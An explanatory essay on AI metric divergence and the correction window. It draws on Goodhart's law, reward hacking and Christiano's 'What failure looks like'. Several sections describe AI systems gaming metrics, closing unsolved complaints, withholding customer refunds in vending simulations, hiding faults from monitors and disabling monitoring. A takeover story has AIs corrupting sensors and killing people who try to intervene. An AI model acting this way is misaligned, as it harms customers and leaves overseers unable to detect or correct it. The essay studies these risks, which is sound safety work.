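# Whether corrective feedback arrives before AI-driven metric divergence becomes uncorrectable

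## What is racing against what?

Developers train AI models to raise a score, and companies judge working systems by one, because the goal they actually care about is hard to measure. That score is the metric (researchers also call it a proxy). A system that searches hard for ways to raise the metric can find some that do nothing for the goal, or that harm it. The resulting gap between the metric and the goal is a divergence. People tend to notice divergences eventually, because something breaks, money goes missing or someone complains. Whether they notice while they can still correct them is an open question in AI safety, and it matters more as companies and governments hand more of their work to such systems.

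Take a telephone company that gives its complaints desk to an AI system and rewards the system for every complaint it closes within a week. While human staff ran the desk, the closing rate was a fair guide to the service, since staff rarely closed a complaint they had not dealt with. The AI system tries thousands of ways to end a conversation and keeps those that work. Some of them solve the fault. Others send the customer a help page and close the ticket when no reply comes within a day, or ask for the same documents until the customer gives up. A customer who comes back opens a new ticket, which the system can close again, so one unsolved fault may count as two or three successes. With made-up figures, the first year might go like this:

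| Month | Complaints closed (the metric) | Complaints solved | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human staff) | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 3 | 81% | 62% | 19 points |
| 6 | 90% | 56% | 34 points |
| 9 | 95% | 46% | 49 points |
| 12 | 97% | 33% | 64 points |

Managers receive the complaint closing rate every Monday. Nobody measures the share of complaints solved, because that would require calling customers back. The gap between the two figures grows by five points a month, but the closing rate looks good all year.

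Parts of this picture exist already. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (raising a reward by means its designers did not want), includes the same trick in a list that pairs shortcuts with honest alternatives. The shortcut is to close tickets without fixing anything, "letting issues re-open as new tickets". Intercom, a software company, sells a support agent named Fin and counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or, in what it terms an "assumed resolution", leaves without asking for further help. In a thread on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), the questioner says that Intercom deducts a resolution when the customer reopens the same conversation, but that this leaves out customers who phone instead. Fin may well help most of the people it talks to,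 but the metric alone cannot separate them from the people who gave up.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came closer to the full pattern. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Klarna's AI Revolution*, its AI assistant cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to under two, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. But customers complained of impersonal service, especially with complicated problems. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the chief executive's admission that the company had made cost "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered. Repeat inquiries may have fallen because answers improved or because customers stopped asking. Neither report suggests that the AI system learned to game its target.

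Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone aims at the measure itself. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalises this for AI. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true goal worse off than ordinary behaviour did. By that definition, reward hacking has occurred at the telephone company by month 3, when the share of complaints solved has dropped below the 66% that human staff managed.

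The definition also explains why nobody saw it coming. Human staff hardly ever closed a complaint by wearing the customer out, so a correlation in their old records carries almost no information about that behaviour. How soon a system reaches such behaviour depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely it searches for ways to raise the metric. *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed this process in a small experiment. A language model, trained on legal questions with a reward for the surface features of a good answer and no penalty for abstaining, learned never to commit itself. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and jargon. The test set held only 84 questions, so the experiment illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how common it is.

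### How the gap shows

Corrective feedback is any signal from the world, such as a failure, a loss or a complaint, that reveals the divergence and prompts a change. At the telephone company, the first signs appear in month 3, when people whose complaints the system has closed start coming into the shops. Refund claims rise in month 5. In month 6, contracts begin to run out and enough customers leave for the finance department to notice. The regulator's letter arrives in month 10.

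Feedback is corrective only if it prompts a change. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told several models to run competing vending machines for a simulated year and make more money than their rivals. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), agents could report problems to management, but every message received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, compared with $655 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

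*Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, a TechRadar article, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then never paid. Inc. quotes from the model's reasoning about a $3.50 refund, in which it weighed the risk of "bad reviews or escalation" against the time the refund would take. Bad reviews and escalation are the signals that should correct such a system, but the model treated them as an acceptable risk. These were simulations with no real customers, and an unpaid refund would normally have more consequences in a live business.

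Outside the laboratory, the signals do arrive, but they are hard to interpret. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) reports that the Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints in North America, logged 22,351 complaints about AI and automation in 2023 and 33,809 in 2025, a rise of about half. But many more companies were using AI by 2025, so complaints would have risen even if the average service had stayed the same.

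AI can also delay complaints from reaching anyone with the authority to act on them. In India, officials quoted in Mint's *Govt may step in to help consumers crack AI chatbot maze* say that companies use layers of bots that block complaints and push consumers towards outside grievance portals. The government plans to set deadlines for improvement, backed by penalties. In Britain, bank customers must normally exhaust the bank's own complaints procedure before going to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that up to a third of a recent sample of complaints to the ombudsman appeared to be largely written by AI, with some citing laws that do not exist, and that checking them slows down outcomes for everyone. The ombudsman does not yet regard this as a major operational problem.

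Corrective feedback sometimes arrives quickly. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. Staff reported that their workloads were rising. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* recounts that their union took the matter to a tribunal and the bank conceded that its assessment had been flawed. Information Age reports that the reversal came within weeks of the announcement. The staff who could see the gap between the bank's claim and their workloads still worked there, and their union could force the bank to respond.

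### The window and the response

The telephone company has less room for divergence. Every lost customer reduces the income available to rebuild a human complaints desk. Suppose that at a divergence of 64 points, the company can no longer afford to rebuild it. This is the point of no return, beyond which people can no longer reverse the divergence with the means they still have. The company reaches it in month 12.

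The correction window runs from when a divergence becomes detectable to the point of no return. "Detectable" means that someone who looked could find it, even if nobody does. An analyst who matched shop visits against closed tickets could have found this one in month 3, so the window is nine months long.

The response time has to be shorter than the window. It is the sum of the delays in noticing, deciding and acting, counted from the same moment as the window. The company notices the problem in month 6, when customers leave. It takes one month to decide and four more to hire and train staff. The total response time is eight months, and the new desk opens in month 11, one month before the window closes. If the managers had waited for the regulator's letter in month 10, the desk would have opened in month 15, three months too late.

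### Three senses of "uncorrectable"

People use the word "uncorrectable" for at least three different situations, and arguments about AI risk often slide between them.

In one sense of "uncorrectable," nobody can undo the damage. Suppose a company's system closes a report that emergency calls from a house are failing, and someone there then has a heart attack and can't reach an ambulance. The company may later rebuild its complaints desk and pay every refund it owes, but no reform will undo that harm.

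In another case, the damage might still be reversible, but nobody has the power to stop the system. This is the company's situation at its own point of no return, when its managers know what is wrong and what would fix it but cannot pay for the fix. People can also lose the power to stop a system because a supplier's contract forbids switching it off, or because the staff who knew how to do the work by hand have left the trade.

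In the remaining situation, nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Suppose the AI system also answers the shops' emails, runs the satisfaction survey and drafts the reports to the regulator. The off switch works and the money is available, but no one sees a reason to use either. The legal experiment in *Better Call Reward* is a small example of this. The trained model's answers grew until they filled the available length, and so lost the format through which feedback from the true goal could have reached the model.

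The size of a divergence does not determine which of these applies, or whether any does. In month 9 the company's gap is 49 points, but if the old staff were still employed in other departments, managers could return them to their old jobs within days, and most customers would end up annoyed but compensated. The closed report about emergency calls might be the only unsolved case among ten thousand, a divergence of 0.01 percentage points, yet it becomes uncorrectable as soon as someone needs the ambulance.

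### Wiener's warning of 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the timing problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a Science article adapted from a December 1959 lecture. He disputed the belief that a machine must stay subject to people because people made it. He granted that people could eventually understand any machine, but argued that they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no longer useful. Human control could fail "by the very slowness of our human actions", as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit a wall. The machine did not need to be cleverer than people in general. The draughts-playing programs of the day could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

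Wiener also distinguished a lack of power from a lack of information. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but falls over because he gets no report of where his limbs are. Wiener thought ataxia could be as disabling as paralysis, and that people working with a fast machine might be in a similar condition, able to turn it off but unaware until too late that they should.

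His business example closely resembles the complaints desk. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example is harsher because the feedback cannot come at all. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, since fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to learn from a war game, and if the game's rules differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

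Wiener drew a conclusion from this that writers on AI safety still quote. If people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the data to intervene before it is done, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they give it is the one "which we really desire", rather than something that only resembles it. The warning applies when people cannot intervene in time, because the outcome then depends entirely on how they first stated the purpose. If they can still intervene, they can get the purpose somewhat wrong and correct it as they go, which is how most institutions work.

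That statement is seldom complete. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes the point that a user's instructions to a present-day AI agent only partly capture what the user means, leaving out requirements so obvious that nobody thought to state them. An agent can follow the instructions exactly and still defeat the user's intention. The telephone company, for example, never told its system that a complaint should be solved before it is closed.

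Wiener traced much of the danger to man and machine working on two different time scales, but he put no numbers on either. For the telephone company, the outcome depends on how fast the divergence grows, how soon it becomes detectable and how long a response takes. If, from month 3, the gap grew by ten points a month instead of five, it would reach 64 points in four and a half months, too soon for an eight-month response. That response would also fail if the gap grew at the old rate but first became detectable in month 6, with six months left. These quantities also affect one another, since a system under strong pressure to close complaints may keep them from reaching anyone, which makes the gap grow faster and show later. The company has the most control over its response time. If it had kept enough experienced staff to reopen the desk in one month instead of four, the whole response would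 take five months, and it would finish with a month to spare even in the case where the gap stayed hidden until month 6.

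## How could every visible failure be fixed while the gap still grows?

The telephone company had one divergence to correct. An economy that ran largely on AI systems would keep producing divergences, and people would probably correct many of them within days. Each correction should make the systems a little better. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), published a short story in which people keep correcting the failures they find and still lose control.

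### A story in which the repairs work

The story opens in a boom, with AI systems running factories, warehouses and shipping, investing money using complicated forecasts, and helping the American military decide which drones to buy. At first people can follow the work, but it becomes harder to judge. Nobody can say why one robot design is better than another, or check a claim about electricity prices six months from now. So people judge by results. They know that the products sell, their investment accounts grow and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. Christiano describes the most likely risks in similar terms in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which pictures a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

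Judging AI by its results leads to some early frauds. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's outgoing messages to make everything look fine.

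People fix all three problems. When a fraud comes to light, even much later, developers penalize the system heavily. When someone corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures. The military checks with satellites instead of relying on messages from the city. These repairs work, and the systems learn that a good report today is worth little if somebody finds a problem next year, so they start to plan for next year as well.

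People then audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices and install a hundred other cameras in case someone tampers with one. Drones become able to commit crimes that nobody can trace to an owner, so governments introduce surveillance and record-keeping that make attacks traceable. Few people understand how these rules work, but they can see that nobody is dying.

At this stage people could still shut the new factories down while experts work out what they do. No country wants to do this alone, because it would fall behind militarily. Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would not want them reversed.

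Meanwhile, AI systems have taken over the checks. They build the sensors and data networks, and they maintain the accountability mechanisms. Years of penalties have trained them towards outcomes in which nobody reports trouble. An inspector who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system.

Some watchdogs still raise the alarm, and for a time their warnings lead to real changes. But a model trained to look for frightening patterns will always find some. Eventually, one type of AI auditor always reports no problem, while a more sceptical type always reports one it cannot demonstrate in terms people understand. People cannot tell the real warnings from the false ones, so they stop reacting to either.

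Then detection fails completely. Machines insert vulnerabilities into the sensors, or destroy the sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the datacentres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. None of this appears in any report. Any disaster visible on camera would also have appeared in the forecasts, and people would have prevented it, so the only kind left by then is the kind that leaves no record.

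### What the repairs select for

Repairing a visible failure may also remove others like it, but it does nothing about failures that nobody has seen. If people then let the system grow, the unseen failures grow with it.

The problem gets worse when the system learns from the fixes. Developers can penalise an AI only for the lies they find. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues, without experimental evidence, that a penalty for lying therefore looks to the AI like a penalty for getting caught, and that the AI will end up avoiding only detection. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar process, which it calls a ratchet, in an imagined takeover by an AI named Alex. Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work, for example by disabling the monitoring. The developers catch some of this behaviour early on and train against it, which favours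 whatever they did not catch.

Suppose a system has 100 faults, 90 that cause visible failures and 10 that don't. Each round of repairs removes all the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, but the system also grows, which adds 50 new faults per round.

In the first case the system learns nothing from the repairs, so each round of 50 new faults has the same mix as the old ones, 45 visible and 5 hidden. In the second case it learns to avoid detection, so the number of hidden faults among the 50 rises each round, from 5 to 10 to 15 and so on.

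| Rounds of repair | Visible (system learns nothing) | Hidden (system learns nothing) | Hidden share | Visible (system learns to hide) | Hidden (system learns to hide) | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 25% | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 3 | 45 | 25 | 36% | 35 | 40 | 53% |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 44% | 25 | 85 | 77% |
| 7 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 15 | 150 | 91% |
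| 9 | 45 | 55 | 55% | 5 | 235 | 98% |

People see only the visible faults. In the first case, these halve after one round and then stay level, which looks like a modest success. But after nine rounds the system has as many faults as it started with, 100, and 55 of them are hidden. In the second case, the visible faults fall in every round, from 90 to 5, so anyone judging by results would call the repairs very successful, even though the total has risen to 240.

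Fixing visible faults also delays the next corrective feedback. Suppose each visible fault has a 1% chance of causing a failure in any given week. With 90 visible faults, people see a failure about every eight days on average, and with 5, about every 20 weeks. If the system doubles in size every six months, it grows by about 3% in eight days and about 70% in 20 weeks. So the next feedback comes when there is much more to correct and people have had less recent practice at correcting it.

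Both cases are too pessimistic in assuming that hidden faults stay hidden, because audits, accidents and whistleblowers expose some of them. If they exposed a fifth of the hidden faults in each round, the number in the first case would level off at 25, where five are exposed and five new ones enter each round. If the system had learned to hide all 50 new faults, the number would climb towards 250 at the same rate of discovery. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how good people are at finding faults that have not yet caused a visible failure, and on whether they stay good at it.

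*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives a reason to expect that they will get worse. Human institutions are at least partly open to inspection, so people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime. Present AI systems are harder to interpret. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed this in a comment, arguing that people can inspect an AI system more closely than a human brain. He conceded that a single AI replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution. Another commenter thought the difficulty would start earlier. Anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a particular post.

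Engineers in most fields depend on trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if this process works for AI, people will probably survive, because they can probably fix the problems they can see. The danger then lies mostly in cases where the process fails, and one basic way it can fail is that problems stay hidden until after a disaster. Wentworth thinks the common practice of training AI on people's approval makes this worse, since it rewards whatever looks good to them.

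Critics replied that he had drawn the line too sharply. Fields differ by degrees in how soon they get feedback and how often they can try again, and researchers can sometimes make a problem easier to test. In the example, that would mean raising the rate of discovery above a fifth. A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether people could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. The essay takes the possibility seriously but still expects an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind to fail.

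### How likely Christiano thinks it is

Christiano wrote that alignment is somewhat harder in the story than he expects, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, and did not offer it as a forecast. These figures do not give a probability for the whole story, because the axes are probably related. Harder alignment, for instance, makes a worse outcome more likely.

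The speed of change matters a great deal. Christiano guessed that the shift from a "kind of weird" world to one that changes beyond recognition would take between 3 and 30 years. His story centres on the three-year version, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought much faster change would be much scarier, and much slower change significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The example above shows part of the reason: if the system took five years to double instead of six months, it would grow by only about 5% during the 20-week wait for a failure, instead of 70%.

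One reader asked why no AI inspector would collect a reward by exposing the plan to take over the cameras. Christiano answered that if an AI could explain the plan so that people could follow it, people would train AI systems to do that. The story therefore depends on plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He counted this among the main ways the story was gloomier than his real expectations. He thought AI systems would more likely have enough time to help solve alignment before events became so hard to follow.

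He also doubted that society would be so competent. In a messier version, AI systems openly commit fraud and steal from people much earlier, and the process for correcting them breaks down amid disputes. People would at least see those failures, but that might not be enough to fix them.

The story develops an idea from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In Part I, Christiano observes that goals are easier to pursue when people can measure them quickly. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system that tries enough strategies will find the second method. For a while, people notice such problems, improve the metrics and add restrictions. As the world becomes more complex, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to systems that also learn by trial and error. Those systems pursue an easily measured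 goal of their own, perhaps over a longer period. The managers of the telephone company would be in this position if they hired a second AI to check the complaints desk and judged that AI by how few problems it left unresolved.

There may be no moment in this process when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and the AI systems' actions look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Part II of the essay adds a more sudden ending, in which many automated systems fail together.

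In a later comment, Christiano said that Part I describes the last period in which people could have done something, and that to an onlooker this period "could be pretty brief". He wrote that if people build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. The correction window may be only a year or two, even though the drift in Part I can seem slow because its steps are small.

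His comments on the essay were also more hopeful than the essay itself. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He argued that most ways of corrupting a sensor would pass through intermediate stages, and that a weaker AI could spot the signs and trigger a penalty. This would stop working eventually, but quite late. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought that people who still had the power to reverse the damage would use their partly aligned systems to do so. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to Part I and questions whether its scenario is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of the objections is decisive.

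### Can a system learn to fool a check that takes a year?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a more specific objection in an exchange with Christiano. He distinguished two types of measurement. "Type 1" measurements take few enough resources to use as feedback during training, which may require a very large number of them. "Type 2" measurements take too many resources for that, but people can use them to judge whether a system already in use is doing a good job, and withdraw it if it isn't. For the telephone company, the closing rate is type 1, while a year-long study with follow-up calls to customers would be type 2.

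Ngo expected society to spend several orders of magnitude more on evaluating one deployed system than on evaluating one training example. He imagined academic disciplines in which thousands of people spend years studying the effects of the most powerful AI systems. Another participant in the thread suggested that a type 2 measurement could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a type 1 measurement, because it would be needed only once.

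Ngo argued that a system gets good at fooling its training feedback because it has many chances to try, but gets no such practice against a slow check that never enters its training. Developers could still favour deceptive systems by accident if they deployed several, waited a year and kept the ones that seemed to do best. But each trial would take a year, and he thought this selection would be very weak compared with deliberate design and experiments that take days or weeks. He therefore expected little pressure on systems to fool the slow checks. The main exception would be a system that deliberately deceived people in pursuit of its own aims, which he regarded as a different and more familiar danger.

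Christiano thought the difference between the two kinds of measurement was smaller than this. Developers want their products to do well on slow checks and will design the training accordingly. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans to train on. He also expected systems to apply what they had learned over short periods to longer ones. Training that covers everything from one second to one month spans about six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years adds only about one more.

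Christiano's main reply was that people can't use a slow check to find out which training methods produce a helpful system if harmful systems also pass it. Suppose one system aims to help people, a second aims to get high ratings from them, and a third aims to gain influence and behaves well to get it. All three may pass the same one-year check, because the bad outcomes also look good over long periods. In his example, people rate the training examples after a week and the deployed system after a year, but they really care about how things look after 100 years. He thought that situation was much better than the real one, but he still saw a significant chance of ending up with systems that worked over one year but not indefinitely.

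Ngo answered that a system only has to avoid going so wrong that it causes a disaster, not stay aligned forever. He said a system that people had mostly used for separate tasks would have to change a great deal before it carried out a systematic plan to deceive them. He also thought a system would be bad at fooling people for most of its training, so it would be more likely to learn to follow their instructions than to learn to appear to follow them. Christiano replied that models were already beginning to respond to quirks in how people rated them.

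Ngo and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Ngo said he no longer fully endorsed his original criticism and had become much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument. Christiano wasn't sure they disagreed much about the numbers. He usually argued to pessimists that people who really tried would have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting systems that generalise well, and to optimists that the chance was no more than 50% or 75%.

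Ngo's argument holds only if the slow checks stay separate from training and the people who make them understand what they find. In the 2021 story, people give up the first condition with their first repair, when they discover a fraud a year late and penalise the system for it. The penalty is sensible, but it turns a slow check into training feedback and gives the system practice against that check. Developers could protect some checks by never training on the results. They would then have to leave certain known faults unpenalised or withdraw the whole system, which may be hard to justify when a penalty would make the problem disappear from view.

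Christiano's position holds only if systems can anticipate a check they have not practised against. It also depends on human understanding falling behind, since otherwise people could find the deception by examining the work itself.

Some recent evidence bears on the first of these premises. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 used reasoning to anticipate bad reviews that would come later, without first needing a year of them. This is a small step towards what Christiano's argument requires. But the model's conduct was still visible, because someone could read its reasoning, and a simulated refund is much simpler than a year-long study by thousands of researchers.

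The evidence on human understanding mostly favours Ngo so far. Commonwealth Bank's staff could tell the bank's claims for the voice bot were wrong, and people who read the legal model's answers in *Better Call Reward* could see it was dodging the questions. In both cases, people could still judge the work without relying on the metric. Christiano's argument applies to work people can no longer judge this way, so a few years of successful repairs to customer service bots would be little evidence of how well people could correct an automated weapons factory.

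## Does harder optimisation make the gap grow without limit?

In the telephone company example, we assumed a steady five points a month. In practice, harder optimisation might widen a gap faster and faster, or hardly at all. Several groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and found that the answer depends mostly on what the metric leaves out and how often it is badly wrong.

### A metric that leaves something out

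Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who wants a robot to improve the world but cannot tell the robot everything she values. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about. Her utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. The robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The rest are called "unmentioned" attributes.

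The attributes compete for resources. The model expresses this as a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the robot has used up the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The robot raises its proxy score step by step, and the score eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible value, or keeps rising forever if there is no highest value.

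Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute k is at its floor, sₖ = bₖ. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This may not matter much if the floors are high. Theorem 2 deals with low ones. For any level of utility u, however bad, the robot will eventually bring utility down to u or below if the floor of even one unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the world never settles, utility may recover for a while, but it keeps falling back. This result holds for every fixed proxy that omits an attribute if and only if the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. Loosely, compactness here means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.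 Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes.

The paper's example is a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the metric, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7.

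| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total utility rises with the metric for more than half of the metric's increase. It peaks at 20, with an even split, then falls as the metric keeps rising. The trade-off is worst at the last step, where the metric gains about 0.1 and total utility falls by nearly 2.

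### How far can utility fall?

In this example, optimising the metric never takes the total below 14.1. The floor at zero is one reason, but a lower floor would make no difference. Because −3 and 3 have the same square, pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the robot has no reason to do it. The example does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as doing so. Their model requires a constraint that rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares falls as a negative attribute rises towards zero.

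A small change makes the example fit. Suppose that positive values still cost their square, but every unit below zero frees one unit of resources, as when a platform saves money by dismissing its moderators and letting harassment spread. The best possible total is still 20. The result of optimising revenue and engagement now depends on how far diversity and well-being can fall:

| Floor for diversity and well-being | Metric | Total utility |
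|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −10 | 15.5 | −4.5 |
| −50 | 20.0 | −80.0 |
| −1,000 | 64.8 | −1,935.2 |

The loss has no limit in the sense that, for any total utility someone names, however bad, some floor is low enough for the robot to reach it. In any one world with fixed floors, the loss is limited because utility cannot be lower than it is when every attribute is at its floor. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in the optimisation itself stops the fall before the floor does, not that every incomplete metric leads to unlimited harm. It doesn't establish how low the real floors are.

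A gap that has a limit can also become uncorrectable. The telephone company can't solve fewer than 0% of its complaints, so its divergence can't exceed 100 points, but it reached its point of no return at 64 points.

### Changing the metric in time

Theorem 2 also assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy. In the second half of the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off.

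On its own, this guarantees no gain, because the robot could destroy any amount of well-being between two checks in exchange for a little revenue. The only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. The paper therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes resources from unmeasured attributes only to spend them on measured ones.

The person must then know how much she cares about each attribute in the current state, including the unmentioned ones. The paper calls this an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained from a slight increase divided by the resources the increase takes:

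sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

On the platform, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so revenue belongs in the metric. When revenue is at 7 and well-being is at 1, the sensitivities are swapped, and well-being belongs in the metric instead. The person puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy and values them as she really does, with everything else held at its present level. Theorem 3 guarantees that any rise in this proxy is a rise in utility within some neighbourhood of the current state. The theorem requires smooth functions with no increasing returns, and a clear difference in sensitivity between the attributes she includes and those she leaves out.

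The size of the neighbourhood determines how often she must look. If the robot changes the world at a speed below ε and she looks every δ, the world moves by less than εδ between looks, and that distance has to fit inside the neighbourhood. Suppose the robot raises revenue and engagement by one point each per month, and she looks every three months. The total is 19.7 at her first look, and she can stop there with most of the possible gain. If she waits until her second look to change the metric, the total will have fallen back to its starting value of 16. If the robot worked twice as fast, the whole gain would be gone by her first look.

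Repeated updates guarantee improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before the best outcome is reached. Reaching the best outcome requires the further assumption that the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant while it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to put into practice, and that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its proxy.

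The knowledge requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Nobody can choose the next metric well without observing what the current one omits, and telephone company managers who could do that would already have found the unsolved complaints. The result therefore supports keeping a separate check on the work, like the slow studies Ngo described. Revising the target every quarter from the same Monday figures would not meet the result's conditions.

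### When a growing gap does no harm

Many metrics cover everything people value, but with errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write this as M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G the goal and ξ the error. They treat optimisation as ranking many candidates by M and keeping the top few, then ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among those few. Under a weak Goodhart's law, this correlation disappears, so selecting harder is useless. Under a strong one, it becomes negative, so selecting harder lowers G.

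Which of these happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, with an error above three standard deviations occurring about once in 740 cases and one above six about once in a billion. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, perhaps only five or six. A candidate can get a very high score because it is very good or because its score includes a very large error. If large errors are common enough, nearly all the top scores come from errors.

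El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of goal and error distributions. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, harder selection improves the goal at first and then makes no further difference. When the error follows a power law instead, the goal improves at first but then falls back towards 0.5, its average without selection.

The damage can begin even with mild selection. In the power-law case, the smallest fraction of candidates that is safe to keep is roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal among all candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. At 0.99, which would look excellent in testing, it is still 14%. Safely choosing the best 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

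In those cases the error is independent of the goal, and extreme selection is no worse than choosing at random. The paper also constructs a case in which extreme selection makes the goal worse without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, so extreme scores come mainly from terrible candidates. This may be plausible, since the fraudulent factory in Christiano's story could report any profit it liked, whereas an honest one can be wrong only by a limited amount.

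Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and add a "benign" outcome, in which the metric becomes less and less informative but the goal keeps rising to its maximum. This happens when goal and error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, then among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

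(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two have no covariance, the expected goal is about 0.8m. Candidates are then worth about 8 at a threshold of 10, and about 80 at a threshold of 100. The gap grows from 2 to 20 and keeps growing as long as the metric does, but people get more of what they want at every step. So a gap that grows without limit is not necessarily harmful, and anyone judging whether it is has to look at the goal itself.

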